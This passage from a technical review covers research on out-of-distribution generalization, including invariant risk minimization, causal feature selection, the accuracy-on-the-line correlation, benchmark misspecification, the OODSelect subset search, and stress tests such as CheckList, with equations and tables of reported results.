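The last stage also has a practical drawback. Dranker and colleagues had to know the shortcut to build environments in which its strength varied. Someone who knows the shortcut could correct for it more directly, whereas IRM was attractive because nobody has to name the shortcut to use it.

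Some of IRM's poor record may come from how people train and test it, as Zhang, Sharma and colleagues argued in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023). They found that earlier work had overlooked batch size (the number of examples the network processes before each update) and that small batches improved IRM and its variants. They also warned that a single test environment can give a false impression of invariance. On Coloured MNIST, for example, a model that always predicts the opposite of what the colour indicated in training would score 90% in the reversed environment, well above the 75% of the shape rule. They recommend testing in several environments with different correlations, which would expose such a model.

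### Do causal features travel better?

All these experiments depend on a training method finding the invariant features. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt instead chose the features by hand. They used 16 classification tasks on tabular data, where each row is usually a person and each column is a fact such as age or education. The tasks include predicting income, diabetes, voting and death in hospital, and the environments are groups such as states or hospitals.

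They sorted the features in every table using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The *arguably causal* group included these features, plus any that plausibly affect the target or that both affect it and are affected by it. A feature was *anti-causal* if the target almost certainly affects it. For diabetes, the four causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and exercise were arguably causal, since diabetes also changes how people live, and high blood pressure was anti-causal.

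Nastl and Hardt then trained many kinds of model on each set of features and chose among them by accuracy in the training environments. That rule normally favours models that rely on shortcuts, but it couldn't do so among the causal models, because their inputs excluded the other columns.

Models with access to all features had the highest accuracy in both old and new environments on all 16 tasks, within error bars. Restricting the features didn't make accuracy more stable either. The drop from old to new environments was significantly smaller with all features on seven tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. On all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments.

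Eight tasks had enough environments to run IRM, AND-mask and three similar methods. On those tasks, the methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Because of the conservatism described earlier, invariant causal prediction returned causes on only one of six tasks.

Sorting features by hand can introduce mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with single features removed or added and with 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these feature sets beat the full set. The exception was in a task about predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested helped. They consider that skill one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception does not support the case for relying on causal features.

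The causal sets are often tiny, which weakens the comparison. For the two tasks based on intensive-care records, they contain five features out of 7,491. On seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models essentially predicted the most common label. A model with so little information can be perfectly stable and still useless. This is a real drawback of the approach, but it is not evidence that causal relations are unstable.

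### Replies to the causal-feature experiments

The first version of the paper, from February 2024, had a blunter title, *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*. In the later version, Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory. The theory requires that the table contain all direct causes of the target and that the link from causes to target stay the same when the environment changes. They think tables like these rarely meet both requirements.

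In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at three of the tasks. Many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between environments, while for many features labelled non-causal that relation hardly changed. They infer that the labels are wrong or that the data lack important common causes. Either way, the experiment didn't compare stable causal features with unstable non-causal ones.

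They add a small simulation in which the target is

$$y = a x + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ contains the other features, and $s$ is 1 in training. A regression on all features predicts better than a regression on $x$ alone if $s$ stays at 1 at test, but worse if $s$ becomes $-1$.

Let $V$ be the variance of $\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$, and suppose that $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are independent with mean zero. Excluding unavoidable noise, the full model's squared error at test is $(1-s)^2V$ and the causal model's is $s^2V$, so the causal model is better only if $s$ is below one half. An unstable feature is therefore worth keeping unless it has lost more than half of its effect, which a mild change between states or hospitals won't cause.

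Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, instead blame hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that affect both the features and the target. If a confounder is more common in one environment than in another, the relation between features and target changes, even when the features cause the target. In one of their simulations, $y$ rises with $x$ inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards. IRM, VREx and GroupDRO produce similar errors.

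Adding a non-causal feature can help here if it carries information about the confounder. This would explain why models that use every feature do so well. It also means some useful relations are specific to an environment, and a method that requires invariance discards them. The explanation fits Nastl and Hardt's results, but so does the simpler one that the shifts were too mild.

### Why ERM is hard to beat

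Ordinary training (ERM) still frequently outperforms invariance methods on realistic benchmarks, according to *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives two reasons. The training environments usually don't determine which features are invariant, and even the right invariant features may predict poorly in the environment where the model will be used.

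A recent improvement on new data came from a model with no invariance guarantee. In *Rethinking GA²Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) cut connected regions out of 40 tabular datasets to use as test data, which creates a pure diversity shift. Their model adds up smooth functions of single features and pairs of features. It lost less accuracy on these regions than LightGBM, a leading method based on decision trees. Smoothness is also an assumption about new data, but it doesn't require data from several environments or a search for causes.

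The strongest evidence against the invariance methods themselves comes from experiments designed to satisfy the methods' assumptions. In Dranker and colleagues' experiment on SNLI, the marker words were a clear example of an unstable shortcut, yet IRM removed less than half of the damage they caused. The experiment used only two environments, though, which may be too few even according to the linear theory. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* used a two-bit problem to show that IRM's practical objective can rank the wrong predictor above the right one, even with unlimited data.

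For the tables of personal records, failed assumptions are the more plausible explanation. States have different rules for food stamps, for example, so the link between a household's circumstances and its benefits differs from state to state. No training method can make that link invariant, so a better optimiser for IRM wouldn't help, though recording more of the relevant variables might.

A few labelled examples from the new environment might help too. Kostin and colleagues study linear regression with plenty of old data, a small labelled sample from the new environment, and a list of feature sets that might be invariant. Their procedure can reliably find the best set if its error is lower than the others' by at least about $\log(M)/n$, where $M$ is the number of sets and $n$ the number of new examples. Simple cross-validation may need a difference of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring constants,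 detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 100 examples instead of 10,000. They also prove that no procedure can do fundamentally better, and that large shifts increase the differences in error between sets. But the result concerns one known target, a much more modest goal than a guarantee for every hospital.

A third possibility is that relying on shortcuts barely reduces performance on the image benchmarks' test data. Coloured MNIST and the SNLI experiment with marker words have an oracle baseline, which shows how much a better method could gain, but PACS and Camelyon17 do not. If 15 methods score within two points of one another on Camelyon17, they may all have failed to remove a shortcut, or there may have been no harmful shortcut to remove. Most of these networks were also pretrained on a large collection of photographs, which makes their scores even harder to interpret.

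Salaudeen (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, derives a condition for telling the two cases apart. A benchmark reliably tests causal methods if the spurious correlations reverse or become much less informative in the new environment. This condition is similar to the one-half threshold in the regression example. On benchmarks with such a reversal, accuracy in the old and new environments should not be strongly positively correlated, and a tester can check this without knowing what the shortcut is.

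## Does accuracy in familiar conditions predict accuracy in new ones?

On many benchmarks, a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on new data almost exactly. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found this across a wide range of datasets in *Accuracy on the Line*, for which they trained more than 3,000 models. But a model that relies on a shortcut should gain in-distribution (ID) accuracy and lose out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, so the two shouldn't rise together. So either harmful shortcuts are rarer than the theory suggests, or the benchmarks don't contain the shifts that would expose them.

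### Thousands of models near one line

Miller and colleagues used pairs of datasets, one familiar and one new. For each pair, they trained many models on the familiar data, measured every model's accuracy on held-out examples from both datasets, and plotted one accuracy against the other. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks.

Both axes of these plots use a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy $a$ is $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so a straight line in percentages can only hold over a limited range, whereas probits have no upper limit. The probit scale also makes the fit substantially better. For example, on a probit line through zero with slope 0.7, ID accuracies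 of 90%, 95% and 99% correspond to OOD accuracies of 82%, 88% and 95%, and these points lie on a curve when plotted as percentages.

The table shows some of the results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that a straight line accounts for. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are standard collections of labelled photographs, and FMoW is a collection of satellite images.

| Training data | What differs in the new data | Models | $R^2$ |
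|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs, collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photographs, collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

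The models lose accuracy on the new data, but the loss is predictable from their accuracy on familiar data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, longer training, more training data and different hyperparameters all changed a model's accuracy on both kinds of data, but the same linear relationship held between the two.

If such a line holds, the best model on familiar data is also the best on new data, so model selection is easy and the dilemma that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz described disappears. But a new training method that raises both accuracies may only have moved a model along the line, which a bigger network could have done too. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest that a method should count as a separate improvement in robustness only if its models lie above the line.

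### Why an unrelated shift produces a line

Miller and colleagues also give a simple model in which the line appears. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and in training the input $x$ has mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. In the new environment, the mean is $(\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta)y$ and the standard deviation is $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, a short calculation gives

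$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term on the right is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, and the second is the deviation from it. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed vector, so the deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = \sigma = 1$ and 100,000 dimensions, the deviation is at most 0.004 with 95% probability.

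This argument requires $\Delta$ to be independent of $\theta$, meaning that the shift is unrelated to what the model learned. A harmful shortcut violates this requirement. If the new environment reverses a feature that models have learned to use, $\Delta$ points against part of $\theta$, and the deviation is largest for the models that rely most on that feature. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about an adversary who chooses $\Delta$ after seeing the models. We should therefore expect the line when shifts are unrelated to the model's weights, but the theory doesn't establish how common such shifts are in practice.

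### Exceptions in the original experiments

The clearest exception was Camelyon17, the dataset of tumour images from five hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread, though strong data augmentation reduced it.

Another exception was CIFAR-10 with random noise added to each pixel independently, where $R^2$ was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. Their theory predicts this improvement, because even in the Gaussian model the linear relationship doesn't hold when the shape of the data's covariance changes. The relationship also failed to hold on an earlier version of iWildCam, which split the training and test data differently.

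Pretraining sometimes changed the line relating accuracy in familiar conditions to accuracy in new ones. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on iWildCam followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, but on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, pretrained networks followed the same line as the others.

Miller and colleagues say that not all distribution shifts produce a linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and they advise against working only on in-distribution accuracy.

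### The claim that shortcuts seldom matter

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have often taken the linear relationship between accuracy in familiar and new conditions as evidence that harmful shortcuts are uncommon in practice. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues (2022) seemed to support this. It found a clear linear relationship on only some datasets, but it found no dataset where more accurate models did worse on new data because they had overfitted to spurious features.

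Mania and Sra proposed another possible, less reassuring explanation for the line, which *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) summarises. In their account, the line appears when the familiar and new data contain similar examples with similar frequency, and a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. Benchmarks with mild shifts could meet both conditions even if the models rely heavily on shortcuts.

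### Inverse correlations in a wider set of models

Teney and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had missed inverse correlations because their models were too similar. They returned to Camelyon17 and took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network, then retrained that layer with the ordinary method (ERM), using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For almost all of the ten networks, the retrained models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

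That pattern was faint, because the ID accuracies barely differed. To get more variety, Teney and colleagues trained 24 last layers side by side and penalised them for responding to the same features. The penalty adds up, over all training images and all pairs of layers,

$$\nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h),$$

where $h$ stands for the frozen features of an image and $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ describes how the output of layer $i$ changes with each of them. Two layers that use the same features get a high penalty. Among the resulting models, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then clearly fell.

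They also showed how one could miss this. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes through the data and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slopes vanished. The plot showed a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy, which is what Wenzel and colleagues had reported for this dataset.

Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations to varying degrees on four of five further datasets, this time without the diversity penalty. One of the four, Waterbirds, is weak evidence about natural data because its designers pasted birds onto backgrounds to create a shortcut. Another, a collection of scientific papers from different years, is stronger evidence.

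Invariance methods are supposed to find models that differ from the ones ordinary training produces, so a model trained to differ from 23 others is relevant even if nobody would normally use it. A plot that leaves such models out can't show whether they would have done better. If they exist, choosing by ID accuracy will reject them, just as the validation rule in the linear unit tests could reject a model that had found the invariant features.

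### A line can break without a shortcut

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the label, can also reverse the correlation. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on OOD error that describes when the noise and nuisance features make that error large.

The likely mechanism is memorisation. If some training labels are wrong, a model that fits them all has to distinguish the mislabelled examples from the rest, and it can use nuisance features to do this. The weights on these features do little harm while the features vary as they did in training, but can do a lot once that changes. If longer training improves the model's use of the real signal and also makes it memorise more, ID accuracy can rise while OOD accuracy falls.

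Sanyal and colleagues note that shortcuts can worsen the inverse correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution accuracy by obscuring the more complex features that matter. But the correlation can also arise without a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training and misleads at test. An inverse correlation is therefore a sign of a problem with choosing models by ID accuracy, whether or not a shortcut is the cause.

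### When can a test reveal a shortcut?

A train-test split is *well-specified* if relying on spurious features lowers OOD accuracy on it, so the test can reveal that reliance. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution shift to make a split well-specified. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line, the strong correlation across models between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, disappears. On a misspecified benchmark, a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the new data (Stanford HAI, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, 2025).

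It isn't enough for the spurious correlation to change. Suppose a model sees two features, an invariant one with mean $y$ and a spurious one with mean $sy$, both with variance 1 and independent noise. In training $s = 1$, so the two are equally informative. The model answers with the sign of the invariant feature plus $w$ times the spurious one, where $w$ measures its reliance on the shortcut. Its accuracy is

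$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+ws}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right).$$

Ordinary training will choose $w = 1$, which is best when $s = 1$. The table compares that model with three that rely less on the shortcut. The last row gives the correlation between the training column and each of the other columns, calculated after converting the values to probits.

| Reliance on the shortcut | Training ($s=1$) | Weaker ($s=0.6$) | Gone ($s=0$) | Reversed ($s=-1$) |
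|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($w=0$) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| $w=0.25$ | 88.7% | 86.8% | 83.4% | 76.7% |
| $w=0.5$ | 91.0% | 87.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| Full ($w=1$) | 92.1% | 87.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Correlation with training | | 0.91 | −0.84 | −0.94 |

The shift in $s$ from 1 to 0.6 lowers the accuracy of the model with full reliance by five points, but that model still beats the invariant one by three. A tester who ranks the four models by OOD accuracy will put the invariant model last and see a strong positive correlation. The ranking of these two models flips only if $s$ falls below $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 0.41. The threshold would be different for features of other strengths. This agrees with Salaudeen's condition at the end of the last section.

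The 0.6 column also rises and then dips, since a model with half the reliance does slightly better than one with full reliance. The diversified models on Camelyon17 followed a similar curve. A mild shift could therefore produce a positive correlation among weak models and a negative one among strong models.

Whether a split is well-specified depends on the training environments as well as the test environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* reports experiments on Coloured MNIST with the reversed environment as the hard case. The worst accuracy remained far below the median after adding a training environment in which colour mostly agreed with the label, but the two were much closer after adding one in which colour mostly disagreed with it. The second addition made the reversal familiar, so learning from colour in the other environments no longer lowered accuracy on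 the same test.

### What the presence or absence of a line establishes

If well-specified splits have no line, then a line is evidence that a split is misspecified. But this check depends on which models are tested. In the column where the shortcut is gone, suppose that every model relies fully on the shortcut but that the models differ in how well they extract the two features from the raw input. If this quality multiplies each model's probits by a number $q$ between 0 and 1, the ID probits are $1.41q$ and the OOD probits are $0.71q$, so the models fall on a perfectly straight line. Yet the best of these models scores 76.0% on the new data, while a model of the same quality that ignored the shortcut would score 84.1%.

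The check therefore works only if the models differ in how much they rely on the shortcut. Miller and colleagues' definition reflects this dependence because it applies to a pair of distributions together with a family of models. A line among 1,000 ordinary models shows that the split doesn't separate those 1,000, but not where a model that ignored the shortcut would fall, unless the plot includes one.

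The absence of a line is weaker evidence about shortcuts. Independent pixel noise broke the line on CIFAR-10 without any obvious shortcut, and label noise can also break it. A benchmark without a line is worth examining, but a tester needs another reason to think that shortcuts are responsible.

### The audit of DomainBed and WILDS

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS show accuracy on the line. They conclude that most are probably misspecified for measuring robustness to shortcuts. They also catalogue the few well-specified datasets and suggest building more from natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change the usual relations in the data without the benchmark's designers stepping in. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers also found spurious correlations to be a concern in a text dataset, Civil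 Comments, which collects comments from news sites.

The HAI article gives a medical example of a problem that a misspecified test can miss. Researchers had trained a model to recognise a collapsed lung, but many of the patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Testing it at a second hospital may not reveal this if most patients with a collapsed lung there also have tubes, because the shortcut would still work even though the images differ, perhaps a lot.

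If the audit is right, the DomainBed results in the last section are only weak evidence against invariance methods, though they aren't evidence for them either. Ordinary training (ERM) matched those methods on the benchmark, but on a misspecified dataset a method that removed every shortcut could easily score lower than ERM, as the invariant model does in the table above.

If data from new hospitals, cameras and years mostly showed mild shifts, a defender of ordinary training can fairly argue that most shifts users will meet may be mild too, and that a model that keeps its shortcuts will usually do better. The audit can't rule this out, because benchmark datasets aren't a random sample of the places where people use models. But the guarantee is about the worst environment, and a test made up of mild shifts provides almost no information about that. Whether the usual or the worst case matters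 more depends on the use. Average performance is probably what matters for sorting holiday photographs, but a rare reversal could be fatal when a model is used to find collapsed lungs.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend that researchers prioritise benchmarks where higher accuracy in familiar conditions does not reliably come with higher accuracy in new ones, and stop relying on averages over many datasets. They also advise against selecting models using an evaluation that doesn't reflect the intended use, since this can favour models that rely on shortcuts.

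### OODSelect

One way to get a well-specified test is to find it inside an existing one. The OOD images from a single hospital may include some on which a shortcut helps and others on which it misleads. If the first group dominates, the total will lie on the line and hide the second. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues built a method called OODSelect to search for the second group. It works as follows:

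1. Train a large number of varied models on the familiar data and measure the ID accuracy of each.
2. Run every model on every OOD example, and record a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. With $N$ models and $d$ examples, this gives a table $Z$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns.
3. Choose how many examples, $S$, the subset should contain.
4. Give each example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

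$$\operatorname{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}$ contains each model's accuracy on the weighted examples. Both sets of accuracies are in probits, and the correlation is taken across models. The second term keeps the size of the subset near $S$. The search favours examples that weak models get right and strong models get wrong, which are rare under Mania and Sra's second condition.

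The chest X-ray experiment used 1,800 models trained on four public collections to decide whether an X-ray shows any abnormality. The OOD images came from a fifth collection. The correlation between the models' ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on all 71,433 of those images, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000.

In the Terra Incognita camera-trap photographs, the correlation between accuracy in familiar conditions and accuracy at a new location was 0.89 over all 6,122 images from that location, but −0.77 over a selected 1,000 of them. The images left out, such as those of bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight, resembled the training data. The selected images included infrared photographs and partly hidden bobcats.

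The next table shows, for each dataset, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count as inverse. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models can't dominate it. The last column gives the ordinary correlation on an equally large set of the images that the models most often got wrong. All the numbers come from the paper's full table of results. For the 55,000 X-rays, that table gives −0.46, but one of the paper's figures gives −0.60.

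| Dataset | All images | Subset (share of total) | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Civil Comments (text) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
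| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found no precise trend, Teney and colleagues found a downward slope, and the OODSelect study found a strong positive correlation over all images. The studies used different sets of models. OODSelect's set was broad, with networks from many families trained both from scratch and after pretraining. A few very weak models can make a correlation strongly positive even if the better models show no trend.

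### Did the search create the pattern?

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used OODSelect to search for a negative correlation and reported finding one. With tens of thousands of images to choose from, such a search could presumably find one by chance alone, so they ran several checks for this.

Most importantly, the researchers divided the models at random. They used 60% to select the images and 20% to choose among versions of the selection, and calculated the reported correlations on the remaining 20%. The correlation persisted in this last group, where it should have vanished if the search had merely exploited chance patterns in the first. The remaining models could still be closely related to the others, so the researchers also tried keeping each family of networks entirely on one side of the split. The correlations became weaker, but the conclusions stayed the same.

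Accuracy in familiar conditions and accuracy in new ones stayed strongly positively correlated on almost every dataset when the new data were randomly chosen subsets of more than a few hundred examples. A subset's small size therefore doesn't explain a negative correlation by itself. Selecting the images that a separate network rated least similar to the training data didn't produce a negative correlation either.

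The remaining check tests whether OODSelect only picks difficult examples. On the X-rays and Civil Comments, it clearly does not. The 55,000 most misclassified X-rays have a correlation of 0.84, almost the same as the full set. The check is less useful for small subsets, where the correlation is often exactly zero, probably because nearly every model gets all of those examples wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. It also fails to rule out difficulty as the explanation at Camelyon17's fifth hospital, where the 5,000 most misclassified images have a correlation of −0.44 and OODSelect's 5,000 have −0.43.

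The rank correlations weaken some of the other results. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that their conclusions don't change when they use ranks, and that is true for the X-rays and Civil Comments. But the rank correlation on the subset is positive for Camelyon17's fifth hospital and for PACS, and for the 1,000 Terra Incognita images it is −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18, compared with the headline figure of −0.77. In these cases a small number of models may account for most of the effect. The evidence for large hidden subsets is therefore strong for two datasets and mixed for the rest. In the NeurIPS version of their abstract, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of aggregation, which fits the table better than the "is often" in another version.

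### From an inverse correlation to a shortcut

The held-out models show that the pattern in the X-rays isn't an accident of the search, but not that shortcuts cause it. Mislabelled images would also produce an inverse correlation, because a model that correctly recognises 90% of them would score 10%, while one that recognises 60% would score 40%.

The same researchers tested general vision-language models, which match images to text descriptions, without training them on any of these datasets. ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected images were positively correlated, and the lowest correlation they list is 0.62. If wrong labels fully explained the inverse pattern, the better vision-language models should also have scored lower on the selected images. This suggests that the pattern comes from something models learn from the particular training data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn that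 the positive correlation doesn't prove vision-language models are robust, since both sets of images may be equally new to the models, or the models may have seen both during training.

Different labelling rules are harder to exclude. The X-ray collections differ in their annotation guidelines as well as in scanners and patients. If the training collections count a slightly enlarged heart as abnormal and the new one doesn't, the models that learned the training rule best will make the most errors on borderline hearts. That would be a failure to generalise, but removing every shortcut from the images wouldn't fix it.

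A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy changes. It can be close to −1 even if the models with the highest ID accuracy are only slightly less accurate out of distribution than those with the lowest. For the X-rays, the loss is limited because the subset contains 77% of the images and accuracy over all images rises with ID accuracy. If accuracy on the other 23% rises by 40 percentage points between a weak and a strong model, accuracy on the subset can fall by at most 12 points, or the total would fall too. A tester would want to see the accuracies themselves before deciding how serious the problem is.

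Patient records give some hints about the cause. The selected X-rays include a higher share of patients in a category of pleural conditions than the full set of new X-rays (68% compared with 61%), and a different share of patients with support devices. The share of normal X-rays is almost the same (39% compared with 38%), so a change in the balance of labels doesn't explain the result. Devices are a plausible shortcut, given the chest tube example, but a difference in how often they appear doesn't prove that the models rely on them.

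Most of the other datasets have no such records. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues had language models propose descriptions of the selected images, such as "frost" and "motion blur" for Terra Incognita, but found this approach unreliable. They point out that networks may use some features that people can't perceive.

OODSelect also requires a lot of computation, with up to 4,200 models trained per dataset, and like the shift measures in OoD-Bench, it needs labels for the new data. The researchers have published their subsets, so anyone can test a new method on them. Such a test would be more convincing if someone first turned a subset into a rule, such as "X-rays with a support device", and checked on fresh images that the better models still do worse.

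## Can a test aimed at one known shortcut find what a new dataset misses?

It can, if somebody already suspects the shortcut. For example, X-rays from a second hospital may not reveal that a model recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube. A tester who suspects this can score the model separately on patients with and without a tube, or edit the tube out of an image and see whether the answer changes. Researchers call a test that probes one suspected weakness a *stress test*. Because it changes one thing on purpose, a failure is easier to explain than one on a new dataset, where many things change at once and nobody has a full list of them.

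### Same training, different models

Stress tests can distinguish models that look identical on ordinary tests. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights, among other things. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

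| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| The same images, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| The same images, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet (new photographs) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On the ordinary test, the copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same. On pixelated images their scores varied more than 20 times as much, and if those scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst copies were about 11 points apart. The ordinary scores were no use for predicting which copies would cope with pixelation. ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, separated the copies much less than pixelation did, although it lowered their average accuracy by 50 points. A very hard new dataset can therefore still be a poor way to find differences between models.

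A second experiment tested for one specific shortcut, relying on gender. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to score how similar two sentences are, again varying only the random seed. On the ordinary test, the models' scores correlated with human judgements at 0.87 to 0.90. The stress test compared "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and with "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. A model that ignores gender should give both pairs the same score. The difference between the two scores correlated with the share of women in the profession at only 0.3 in some versions and at 0.7 in others. The more accurate versions were only slightly more likely to rely on gender (a rank correlation of 0.21).

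D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that score equally well on in-distribution (ID) data but behave differently elsewhere. On Coloured MNIST, by contrast, a model that ignores colour loses ID accuracy. In an underspecified problem the shortcut is optional, so removing it may not lower ID accuracy, and whether a model uses it may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. In a preliminary experiment, a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records did just as well on ID data without access to the time of day, although versions trained with it relied on it to varying degrees.

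A stress-test result is therefore evidence about one set of learned weights. To compare two training methods, a tester has to train each with several random seeds.

### Unit tests for language models

The closest relative of the programmer's unit test is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced as a method and a software tool for testing language models one capability at a time. A capability might be handling negation or recognising names. For each one, the tester tries to write three types of test:

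- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known answers. The tester writes a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and the tool fills the slots to produce many sentences like "I didn't love the food", all of them negative.
- An *invariance test* makes a change that shouldn't matter. Replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline should leave the predicted sentiment unchanged.
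- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should push the output one way, if at all. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its predicted sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests partly avoid the oracle problem. The tester only needs to know how the outputs before and after a change to a tweet should be related, not the tweet's correct label.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services for sentiment analysis, mostly in late 2019, along with two research models fine-tuned on film reviews. These are some of the failure rates:

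| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences with a clearly positive or negative adjective | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Place names swapped | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Negative phrase added | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| "The food is not poor" and similar | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" and similar | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

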